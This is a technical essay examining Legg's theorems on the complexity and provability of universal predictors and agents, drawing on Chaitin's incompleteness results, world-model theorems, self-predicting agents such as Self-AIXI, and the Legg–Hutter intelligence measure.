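For prediction tasks, the bound on agents is nearly as tight as the one on predictors. Legg's predictor stores the number of programs that write forever and takes about n + 2 log n bits, and adding a fixed routine turns it into an agent. The routine picks the observed bits out of the history, passes them to the predictor and sends the prediction as the action. Ignoring constants, the resulting agent eventually succeeds on every prediction task of complexity up to n.

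This construction doesn't work for environments in general. The obvious counterpart would store the number of environment programs up to n bits long that always give a response. It would discard those that disagree with the history and act optimally for the first one left. In a prediction task, the agent sees the correct bit whatever it answers, so every candidate that causes an error is discarded. In other environments, the agent may never see the evidence that would rule out a wrong candidate. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5 and lever B always gives 1, but under the first candidate B gives nothing. The agent pulls A, receives 0.5 as expected, and has no reason to try B.

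Occasional exploration would fix that case, but it can't help where a mistake is permanent. Legg describes an environment with two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none. Swapping the doors gives a second environment of almost the same complexity. No agent, however complex, can be sure of choosing correctly in both.

The bound should therefore be stated for prediction tasks, or for a larger class of environments that includes them and still allows one agent to succeed in every environment. A bound for agents that act optimally in every environment up to complexity n is vacuous once n is large enough to include both versions of the two doors, because no such agent exists.

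### Two statements in Legg's thesis

In chapter 4 of the thesis, Legg answers critics of his intelligence measure, such as Edmonds, who had argued that the "No Free Lunch" theorem makes any universal definition of intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem gets the same weight. Legg replies that it doesn't apply because his measure gives more weight to simple environments.

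He then considers whether a more general theorem of this kind might limit how intelligent an agent can be on his measure. Such a theorem would have to apply only to computable agents, since AIXI faces no such limit, and it would suggest that his definition was too broad. He writes that "we know of no such result" and refers the reader to chapter 5. Two pages later, he opens that chapter by claiming that the limits on predictors carry over to computable agents.

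The two statements are compatible because they are about different kinds of limit. The unknown result in chapter 4 would be an upper limit on the intelligence of all computable agents. The theorem in chapter 5 gives the number of bits an agent needs to cover every prediction task up to complexity n. It sets no such upper limit, because for any n, some computable agent has enough bits.

Failure also counts differently in the two chapters. In chapter 5, an agent that fails on a single task of complexity 10,000 hasn't covered the tasks up to that level. On the Legg–Hutter measure, the same failure lowers the agent's score by at most 2^(−10,000), the weight of that task. Legg's conclusion that very powerful learners are necessarily complex is therefore correct if "powerful" means succeeding on every prediction task up to a high complexity, but the theorem doesn't establish it if "powerful" means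 scoring well on the measure he had defined one chapter earlier.

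## Can a powerful predictor or agent be proved to be powerful?

Legg also concluded in his 2006 paper that nobody can discover extremely powerful reinforcement learning algorithms mathematically. This conclusion rests on a theorem about proofs in formal systems. A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference, and a program can check whether a given text is a valid proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the theorem, every consistent formal system F that can express the relevant statements has a number m such that, if n is greater than m and a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, F contains no proof that p does so.

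A single unprovable program is easy to construct. Any predictor can be modified to check the first k proofs in F before its k-th prediction, and to loop forever if they contain a contradiction. If F is consistent, the loop never starts. But a proof in F that the modified program always halts would yield a proof in F that F is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system with enough arithmetic. Deleting the added check removes the obstacle. Legg's theorem is stronger because, above m, no program with the required ability can be proved to have it, however the program is written.

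### The proof by searching through proofs

Legg modelled his proof on a theorem from the 1970s by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who explains it in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982). For every formal system that proves only truths, there is a constant c such that the system can't prove that any specific string has a complexity above c, although all but finitely many strings do. Chaitin compares the proof to Berry's paradox about the first number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words, a description that itself names the number in a few words. Suppose a short program searches the system's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above a billion bits, and then prints that string. If the search succeeded, the string would have a short program, contradicting the proof, so the search can never succeed. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025)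 illustrates the theorem by supposing that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has a complexity of 5,000 bits. Nearly all 6,000-bit strings then have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but ZFC can't prove this for any of them.

In Legg's version, the program searches F for a proof of any statement of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", with n fixed, and prints the first such p. The program consists of a description of F, a routine that goes through the proofs, and the number n, which takes about 2 log n bits. Suppose n is 10,000 and everything else takes 5,000 bits. If the search finds a predictor p, we can make the same predictions by running the search and then running its output, so K(p) is at most about 5,027 bits. But if the loop that builds diagonal sequences takes 100 bits, the complexity theorem implies that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity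 up to 10,000 must have a complexity above 9,900. These bounds contradict each other, so the search finds nothing. With the same program sizes, the bounds conflict for every n from about 5,125 upwards.

### Is consistency enough?

The published proof uses more than consistency. Legg assumes that the program the search finds learns every sequence up to complexity n, which follows only if F proves no false statements of this form. Logicians call a system sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore gives a consistent system with a false axiom. A program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic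 and outputs 0 when it finds one will run forever, but the new system proves that it halts.

If "can express" means only that F has a notation for the statements, the theorem fails for some consistent systems. For example, a system could have a symbol for "learns every sequence of complexity up to" and axioms asserting this of every program and every n. If it has no other axioms about programs or numbers, nothing in it can contradict these, so it is consistent. It proves every statement of this form, true or false.

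*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) shows that consistency is enough for Chaitin's theorem if the system includes a weak form of arithmetic. Suppose the system proved that a string's complexity exceeds 5,000 bits, but a 4,000-bit program prints that string. Running the program is a finite computation, which even weak arithmetic can verify step by step. The system would therefore also prove that the complexity is at most 4,000 bits, so it would be inconsistent.

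This shortcut isn't available for Legg's statements, because a finite computation can't always show that a false one is false. A program may fail as a predictor by never halting on some string, or by making an error every million steps forever, and no finite run can establish either failure.

But F can carry out the diagonal construction itself. Let d be a program that searches F for a proof that some p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then writes the diagonal sequence of that p. When n is 10,000, d takes about 5,127 bits. Suppose the search succeeds. F can then prove the following:

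1. The search in d ends and produces p, because this is a finite computation.
2. p halts on every string, because this is part of what it means to be a predictor. So d writes an infinite sequence, and p gets every bit of it wrong.
3. d is shorter than 10,000 bits, so its sequence is one of those that p learns. So p makes only finitely many errors on it.

F would therefore prove both that p always errs on this sequence and that it eventually stops erring, which makes F inconsistent. The argument doesn't depend on whether the original statement about p was true, so Legg's theorem holds for any consistent system with enough arithmetic to formalize these steps, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, and even for the unsound system above. The conclusion is also slightly stronger, since above m such a system proves no statement of this form, true or false.

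### What the theorem rules out for agents

For agents, the program searches for a proof in F that some deterministic agent π eventually succeeds on every prediction task of complexity up to n. If F is sound, any agent it finds has complexity above n minus the three constants in the earlier derivation. But the search program again describes that agent in a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log n, which is too few when n is large. If each of the three routines takes 100 bits and the search takes 5,000, no such proof exists once n reaches about 5,325. F can also construct the diagonal task, so consistency is again enough, given the same amount of arithmetic.

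The complexity bound applies even to agents that get just one bit right in every task, so the limit on proofs does too. Above the threshold, F can't prove that any particular deterministic agent will earn a reward at least once in every prediction task of complexity up to n. A sound F also can't prove that an agent succeeds in every environment in a larger class that includes these tasks.

These results concern certifying a given agent. Engineers could still build an agent that has the ability and benefit from it, though they would have no proof of how far its ability extends. The theorem is a practical obstacle only for people, or agents that act on proofs, who insist on having that proof before they proceed.

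Many other guarantees can still be proved, including some that cover sequences of unlimited complexity. For example, Legg proves that his short predictor for quickly computable sequences learns every sequence whose first n bits can be computed in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. The corresponding agent has the same guarantee for prediction tasks. The unprovable guarantees restrict only a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so they also cover sequences that take far longer to compute.

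### One missing number

"Impossible to discover mathematically" is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, and Legg's own near-optimal predictor is the best argument against that claim. The predictor can be described in a few lines and stores a single number h, the number of programs of length up to n that write forever. A single ordinary proof shows that, for every n, the predictor works if the stored number is right. F can also prove that h lies between 0 and 2^(n+1) − 1. For n = 10,000, F can therefore prove that at least one program on an explicit list of 2^10,001 learns every sequence up to complexity 10,000, but it can't prove this of any particular program on the list.

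We can't try the programs and discard the bad ones, because their faults may not show up in any test we could complete. If the stored number is too high, the program eventually waits for other programs that have stopped writing, and hangs. If it is too low, the program always halts, but the program that generates the data may be slow and repeatedly fail to finish in time.

Because the program can be proved to work if h is right, one new axiom giving the value of h would be enough to prove that it works. Chaitin describes a similar axiom for halting, which gives the number of programs shorter than N bits that halt. This number can be written in N bits, and someone who knew it could run all the programs shorter than N bits until that many had halted, then conclude that the rest never would. But he calls even this ideal axiom useless in practice, because deducing anything from it takes far too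 long. The predictor that stores h also has to wait for very slow programs, so knowing h wouldn't make it practical.

Chaitin also urged mathematicians to be more willing, as physicists are, to adopt new axioms because they are useful and supported by evidence. It is hard to see what evidence could favour one value of h over the next, because watching a program for even a trillion steps does not show whether it will later stop writing bits or start again.

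There is also a good reply in Legg's defence. The missing number h makes up nearly the whole program, about n of the predictor's n + 2 log n bits. It cannot be described much more briefly, because the predictor would then be simpler than the complexity theorem allows. For the same reason, no algorithm can take an arbitrary n and output a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n. The algorithm and n would together describe the predictor in about 2 log n bits plus the algorithm's length, which is too few when n is large. This holds whether or not the algorithm uses proofs. Salehi and Seraji prove a parallel result for Chaitin's theorem. An algorithm can compute a suitable constant from a description of the formal system, but no algorithm can produce, for every system, a string whose complexity is above that constant.

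So mathematicians can discover the design, but no algorithm can compute h for every n. Legg thought that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", because the theory would be too complex to work with. But trial and error on a computer is also an algorithm. It can reach a predictor of complexity n only if its own program is about that long or it gets the missing bits from outside, for instance from data or random choices. Tossing n + 1 coins would give the right value of h with a probability of one in 2^(n+1), and no experiment could confirm that the value was right.

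### How large is m?

Legg estimated, without giving a calculation, that m would be "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of F and the reference machine, and concluded that the bound isn't vacuous. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, or roughly two lines of text, and the search program would have to fit a proof checker into that space. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a much more cautious figure for the constant in Chaitin's theorem, which comes from the same kind of search program: no more than about 100,000 for most natural choices. Even 100,000 bits is only 12.5 kilobytes, far less than most everyday software, so Legg is probably right that the bound isn't vacuous on ordinary machines, though his figure of 1,000 is much less secure.

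The value of m also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines can change m by as much as the length of an interpreter. Under Hutter's standard for a natural machine, that length can be nearly 100,000 bits, about a hundred times Legg's estimate.

We can make m as large as we like by choosing an artificial machine. Suppose the machine accepts a program only when a million zeros come before it. No sequence then has a complexity of a million or less, so any program that provably always halts also provably learns all sequences of that complexity, because there are none. Therefore m is at least a million.

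It can also make m vanish. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) shows that for any sound system with enough arithmetic, a suitable numbering of programs reduces Chaitin's constant to zero. Raatikainen defines a string's complexity as the number of the first program that prints it, not the length of the shortest one. He gives number 0 to a program that searches the system for a proof that some string has complexity above 0, then prints that string. Anything it printed would have complexity 0, so a sound system can't contain such a proof and the search never succeeds. A similar construction works for Legg's theorem. We can design a machine on which a one-bit program searches for a certified predictor and then writes its diagonal sequence. On that machine, F can't certify that any predictor learns even the sequences of complexity 1.

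Raatikainen argued against a popular reading of the constant as a measure of a theory's strength. Chaitin had encouraged this reading by saying that a twenty-pound theorem cannot be derived from ten pounds of axioms. Van Lambalgen (1989) had already criticised it in *Algorithmic information theory*. According to Raatikainen, van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many theories of different strengths between Peano arithmetic and set theory share the same constant, and that nobody even knew whether set theory's constant was higher than Peano arithmetic's.

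Raatikainen identifies what determines the exact constant. To prove that a string's complexity is greater than e, a system must rule out every program numbered up to e as a source of that string. It can't do this once e reaches the number of the first program that has no output but that the system can't prove has none. Which program this is depends on the numbering, and adding an axiom that it has no output raises the constant. By adding finitely many such axioms to a very weak arithmetic, Raatikainen obtains a system with a higher constant than second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. The resulting system still proves hardly any mathematical results.

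He also points out that a search program gives only an upper bound on the exact constant. No general method finds the exact value, because with one, you could keep adding the missing axiom and list every program that never halts, which would solve the halting problem. A value of m calculated from the length of a search program is therefore also only an upper bound. Even if the program fit into 1,000 bits, certificates might run out at a much smaller n.

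Chaitin's reading still has defenders. In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen prove a version of his principle for a different complexity measure that doesn't depend on how statements are numbered. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) proposes a new way to vindicate Chaitin's claims, based on later extensions of the theorem.

Legg's theorem requires only that some m exist for each formal system and machine, so it holds whether or not the criticisms are right. The criticisms do affect a chart in Legg's thesis, where a horizontal line separates provable algorithms from the region of Gödel incompleteness. The line's height depends on the chosen machine as well as the formal system, so it doesn't mark a fixed level of ability above which proof becomes impossible. Some capable predictors below the line also lack a proof, including any that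 first check F for contradictions.

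## Does acting well require predicting well?

Legg extended his limits to agents because he thought an agent must predict which actions will bring reward. His bound for prediction tasks does not depend on this claim. If the claim were right, though, any agent that did well in a complex environment would need a predictor good enough for that environment, and Legg's theorems would apply far beyond tasks in which the agent predicts bits.

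### The case for an inner predictor

AIXI fits Legg's description because it combines a predictor with a search through possible plans. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this predictor, the mixture ξ, as Solomonoff's prior M extended to include actions.

AIXI is only one design, and other good agents might work differently. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem with a much more general conclusion, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that certain regulators follow a deterministic rule. That rule could be to take the same action in every state, which would not make the regulator a model of the system.

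A stronger theorem first appeared as *General agents need world models*. It covers environments with finitely many states, which the agent can see. In each state, every action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Instead of rewards, the agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

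The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth n, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

Let p be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. For a deterministic agent that meets these conditions, someone who can see only how it responds to different goals can compute an estimate p̂ with

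|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. When the agent is nearly perfect and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, where n is the depth.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever in a certain room drops the agent into the cellar with probability 0.3. The agent's goal is either to step left first and then land in the cellar at most k times in 100 pulls, or to step right first and then land there more than k times in 100 pulls. Its first step shows which bet it has taken. The agent can always get back to the lever eventually, so only the lever's probability affects its chances of winning either bet.

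A good agent steps right when k is 20, because the second bet is much more likely to succeed, and left when k is 40. If we raise k by one at a time, a perfect agent first steps left at k = 30, which gives the estimate 30/100. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can take the worse bet only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so the agent must switch somewhere between 28 and 32. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table of probabilities.

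Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. With 500 steps and goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more, it was 0.031. Deeper goals helped the agents trained on 500 steps only slightly, reducing their average error to 0.155 at depth 600.

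The method still worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so none met the theorem's condition. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn a model from their training data and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from agents designed to learn one. Only the theorem supports the claim that other competent agents also contain a model.

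The theorem doesn't cover short-sighted agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Suppose two buttons each open a door with the same probability. Always pressing the first button is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so we can't infer the probability from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract even a rough model from such an agent. Agents with longer horizons may also know little about rare events. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is nearly 0.005, about five times the probability itself.

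### How far does the theorem reach?

Later papers relax several of the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For randomised agents, his proof needs a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent in the lever example could toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets, then do its best to win the one it chose. It would succeed half the time whatever the value of k, which is at least half the best achievable rate, and its first step would reveal nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces competence at every goal with average competence over a set of test goals, which is closer to what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment.

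*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows, however, that if an agent isn't competent at the relevant goals, we can't infer the environment from its behaviour, because the same behaviour would count as competent in a different environment. So we can trust an extracted model only if we already know that the agent performs well in the real environment.

The agents in Legg's framework also differ from these agents in having a single goal, reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that the behaviour of an agent with one goal doesn't contain full information about its environment, and tries to measure how much it does contain. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier proofs extract the model by changing the goal or task given to the agent. It asks instead what an agent's memory must contain when the agent isn't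 told which task it faces.

Another difference is that the theorem concerns agents that are competent from the start. The lever test uses only the agent's first step, before it has pulled the lever, so the information about the lever must already be in its program. A fixed routine can compute the table of probabilities from the agent, so the agent can't be much simpler than the table. For a random environment like the one in the experiment, a table of similar accuracy takes a few thousand bits.

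A learning agent doesn't need those bits in its program, because it can learn them by pulling the levers and counting what happens, just as Legg's short predictor reads a million-bit block from the data. Legg's theorem is about learners of this kind. The result of Richens and colleagues therefore supports the idea that a general agent ends up with a model, but it doesn't show that the program that learned the model had to be complex.

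### Two environments that need no predictor

For an agent with a single goal, acting well can be easy even when predicting is hard. For example, let ω be one of Legg's sequences that no predictor shorter than a million bits can learn. In each cycle, the agent presses button A or button B, and the environment shows the next bit of ω. The reward is always 1 for button A and 0 for button B.

A tiny program that always presses A earns the maximum reward, but a program that learns to predict the observations needs at least a million bits. An agent that isn't told in advance which button gives the reward can press each one once and then keep pressing the one that gave it.

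A defender of Legg could reply that the agent still predicts its rewards, even though it ignores the observations. Hibbard's argument was also about predicting rewards. To address this, we can make the rewards depend on ω too. The environment now gives a reward of 0.8 if the next bit is 1 and none if it is 0, and pressing A adds 0.2 in both cases.

| Button | Reward if the next bit is 0 | Reward if the next bit is 1 |
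|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 |

Always pressing A is still optimal, because A gives 0.2 more reward than B whichever bit comes next. But the reward for pressing A reveals the bit, so a program that learned to predict the agent's rewards could also predict ω. That program would have to be about a million bits long, while the optimal agent is as short as before. We can make this gap as large as we like by replacing ω with a sequence that is harder to predict.

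The agent can also learn which button has the bonus without predicting anything about ω. It tosses a coin to choose a button for a few hundred cycles, then compares the average rewards. After 100 presses of each button, the typical error in the difference is at most about 0.06, well below the bonus of 0.2. A fixed schedule would be riskier, because ω might have its ones in the same cycles in which the agent tries B. Medical researchers randomise for the same reason, and they can find out which of two drugs works better without predicting which patients will recover.

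To act well, an agent only has to rank its actions. Any part of the reward that is the same for every action doesn't affect the ranking, so the agent doesn't need to be able to predict it. In a prediction task, however, action 0 is better exactly when the next bit is 0, so ranking the actions amounts to predicting the sequence, and Legg's bound applies.

A program of a few bits can predict that A will yield more reward than B. Even if we count that ranking as a prediction, Legg's theorems concern programs that correctly predict every bit of a sequence from some point on. The two environments therefore refute the general claim that a good agent must contain a good predictor of its environment or its rewards. They do not refute the bound for prediction tasks, because an agent that always presses A is useless in those tasks.

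A universal agent doesn't have to predict its observations. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that predicts only its own returns, where a return is the discounted total reward over a fixed number of future cycles. For each action, AIQI estimates the return it would get by taking that action now and then acting as usual. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally chooses at random.

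Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin ε, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1, its expected return eventually stays within ε of the best achievable from its own history. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 per cycle, their proof allows a random choice in at most one cycle in a thousand. They conclude that this kind of optimality doesn't require an explicit model of the world. This doesn't contradict the result of Richens and colleagues, which concerns agents that must handle many goals.

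But AIQI still predicts more than it needs to. The proof assumes that one of AIQI's candidate predictors gives the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. In the environment with the bonus, the returns depend on future bits of ω, so that predictor has to account for those bits even though they don't affect the ranking of the buttons.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A good predictor does not always make a good agent. One obvious design trains a sequence model on records of an expert at work, uses it to predict the expert's next action, and then carries out that action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why this can fail. The DeepMind group that wrote it included Hutter and Legg.

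In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on many records of the expert opening a box, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random, say box 1. It then records this choice as if the expert had made it. Since the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, the model now gives finding the prize a probability of one, although the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

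The error can build up when feedback is slow. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, the prize stays in the same box, and the model picks several times before any box is opened. Each time the model picks box 1, it multiplies its odds for box 1 by nine. After five such picks in a row, the odds are 59,049 to 1, although the model has learned nothing about the boxes.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning changes made from outside the process that generated the records. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the chosen box and o what the box turns out to contain. The two ways of updating beliefs about θ are

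- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The second rule leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made choice a if the prize were in place θ. Under this rule, the model learns from the effects of its actions but not from the choices themselves, so choosing box 1 leaves its beliefs unchanged until it sees what is inside.

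A predictor may not contain the information needed to apply this remedy. Suppose that in a different game, the expert picks a box at random and an assistant then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same as in the original game, so models trained on either set would make identical predictions. But after choosing a box, a model should give a probability of one half that the prize is there in the original game, and be certain of it in the new one. To act well, the model needs to know whether the prize's location influenced the choice or the choice influenced the location.

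The delusion doesn't arise if the model's observations include the prize's location or are rich enough to reveal it. AIXI instead avoids the delusion because its mixture ξ takes actions as inputs and assigns them no probabilities, so AIXI's choices can't count as evidence about its environment. Hutter suggested exploring a variant in which the universal prior also covers actions, and later researchers developed agents that predict their own actions.

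### Agents that predict themselves

Catt and colleagues proposed one such agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, while Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions. It has a mixture over policies as well as a mixture over environments. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes the policy mixture as a self-model that gives more weight to the policies that best predicted the agent's past actions. Self-AIXI estimates the reward from taking each available action now and then behaving as the self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

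Because the two mixtures are separate, the agent's actions change its beliefs about itself but not about the environment, so the prize-or-frog delusion doesn't arise. But a wrong self-model can keep the agent in a bad habit. Suppose button B gives a reward of 0.1, while button A gives nothing on the first press and 1 if the agent presses it again immediately. If the self-model predicts that the agent will press B after A, the agent expects less reward from starting with A than from pressing B. It keeps pressing B and never discovers that it would choose A again after pressing it once.

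According to Kim and Lee, Catt and colleagues relied on unjustified assumptions in trying to prove that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally. Kim and Lee repair the proof by having the agent occasionally act at random. In the example, the agent would sooner or later press A by chance, press it again because the second press gives a reward of 1, and correct its self-model. Its expected return then eventually stays within a margin of the best achievable, and the margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

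The repaired proof still assumes that the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and the agent's own policy, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy because the policy depends on the list of hypotheses, so adding the policy to the list changes the policy. The usual solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when either definite answer would make itself false.

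*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two mixtures into one. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, its environment and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions and observations together, so its actions can be evidence about the world, which Meulemans and colleagues regard as an advantage.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI system. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory compares actions by their effects. Neither copy can influence the other, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point. Under evidential decision theory, a copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, so it expects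 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of such agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium" if the agents have a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is close to the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to itself. A policy that is best according to those beliefs may not actually be best. They then use reflective oracles to construct agents that have a grain of truth and whose hypotheses include every computable universe. The prior favours universes that contain similar agents, because a program can describe several copies of one agent more briefly than several unrelated agents.

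Treating one's own action as evidence is a mistake with the boxes but can be justified with the twins. The model picks its box at random, so its choice is unrelated to the prize, and it errs by treating that choice as an informed expert's. The twins are copies running the same program, so the choice of one indicates the choice of the other. An agent that predicts itself can distinguish these cases only if its hypotheses correctly describe how it makes its own decisions, and a model trained only on records of an expert has no such hypothesis.

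## What does the limit cost an agent on the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure?

The limit guarantees only an extremely small loss in score, because an agent that fails one task loses at most that task's weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound.

### The price of the diagonal task

A deterministic, computable agent of complexity k gets every answer wrong on the prediction task built from its own diagonal sequence. If the fixed routines that turn the agent's program into this task take c bits, the task's complexity is at most k + c, so its weight is at least 2^(−(k + c)). If a correct answer in cycle t earns a reward of 2^(−t), the agent's total reward on this task is 0, while an agent with the sequence built in earns 1.

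We can compare the agent's score with the sum of the best scores in each environment,

Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) · V*(μ),

where V*(μ) is the most that any agent can expect to earn in μ. No agent exceeds V* anywhere, so the agent can't make up for its failure elsewhere. It falls short of this sum by at least 2^(−(k + c)).

Even if we ignore c, that is only about 8 × 10^(−31) for k = 100 and 9 × 10^(−302) for k = 1,000. With 300 bits of routines, the figures are 4 × 10^(−121) and 5 × 10^(−392). Some agents lose more because their diagonal sequences are simpler than the agents themselves. If the task for 101010… takes 20 bits, an agent that gets every bit of the sequence wrong loses about 10^(−6).

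But a single agent may not be able to reach the sum of the best scores, and AIXI doesn't. In the tasks for 0000… and 1111…, the first answer is worth half the total reward, and the agent must give it before seeing any data, so no agent can be sure of getting it right in both. If each task has a complexity of at most 50, every agent falls short of that sum by at least 2^(−51), or about 4 × 10^(−16), which is far more than the guaranteed loss on the diagonal task.

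The score an agent loses on its diagonal task is therefore not a lower bound on the gap between its score and AIXI's. An agent can fail that task and do better than AIXI elsewhere. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car system, which starts with knowledge of our world and would drive better than a universal agent. Hibbard (2008) notes in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, for any n, a finite table of AIXI's possible behaviour is enough to define an environment that gives AIXI no reward in the first n cycles and another agent the full reward.

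The two standards also weigh early answers differently. In these prediction tasks, the first ten answers determine more than 99.9% of the reward. An agent that gets the first 20 bits wrong and all later ones right has learned the sequence by Legg's definition, but it receives almost no reward. Hibbard makes a similar complaint about the measure in general, that lucky early choices in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

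### How close can a computable agent come to AIXI?

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum or the minimum score. They discount rewards and scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so the scores of two agents that act alike for the first m cycles differ by at most the share of the discount that falls after cycle m. With a discount of 0.9 per cycle, that share is below 0.01 after 44 cycles. An agent with a lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first 44 cycles therefore scores within 0.01 of AIXI. An agent with a table copied from one that minimises its reward gets equally close to the minimum.

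With two actions and two possible responses, the table has 2^44 − 1 one-bit entries, or about 2.2 terabytes. Legg did not object to such agents. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its answers in a huge table, and Legg replied that if an agent succeeds in a wide range of environments, it doesn't matter whether it is clever or "absurdly inefficient".

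Leike and Hutter do not prove that a near-maximal agent must be very complex. A single stored number can replace the large table, as in Legg's near-optimal predictor. This number is the sum of the probabilities that ξ gives to all possible runs of responses, for every run of actions up to 44 cycles long. With two possible actions, the sum is below 2^45, so it takes 57 bits to store when rounded down to 12 binary places.

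In Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, a program can approximate ξ from below, raising its estimates until their total reaches the stored number. Its errors then add up to at most 2^(−12), or about 0.0002. The program next searches for the best plan over 44 cycles. Ignoring later cycles lowers its score by at most 0.0097, so it scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

The rest of the program is the same for every margin, apart from a few bits that set the number of cycles and the precision. Halving the margin takes about eight more stored bits, and a margin of one in a million takes about 160. Nobody could find the stored number, and the program would be too slow to use. It would score almost as high as AIXI but still get every bit of its own diagonal task wrong.

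### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

AIXI has the maximum score only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter show how much this choice can matter by constructing a "dogmatic prior."

Let π be any computable policy, such as always taking action 0. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. A new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. It is still universal because it contains every environment in ξ.

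ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so its observations never shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, AIXI continues to assign 99% probability to deviation ending all reward. Its expected reward from deviating is therefore less than 0.01 out of a maximum of 1, so it follows π whenever the expected reward from π exceeds 0.01.

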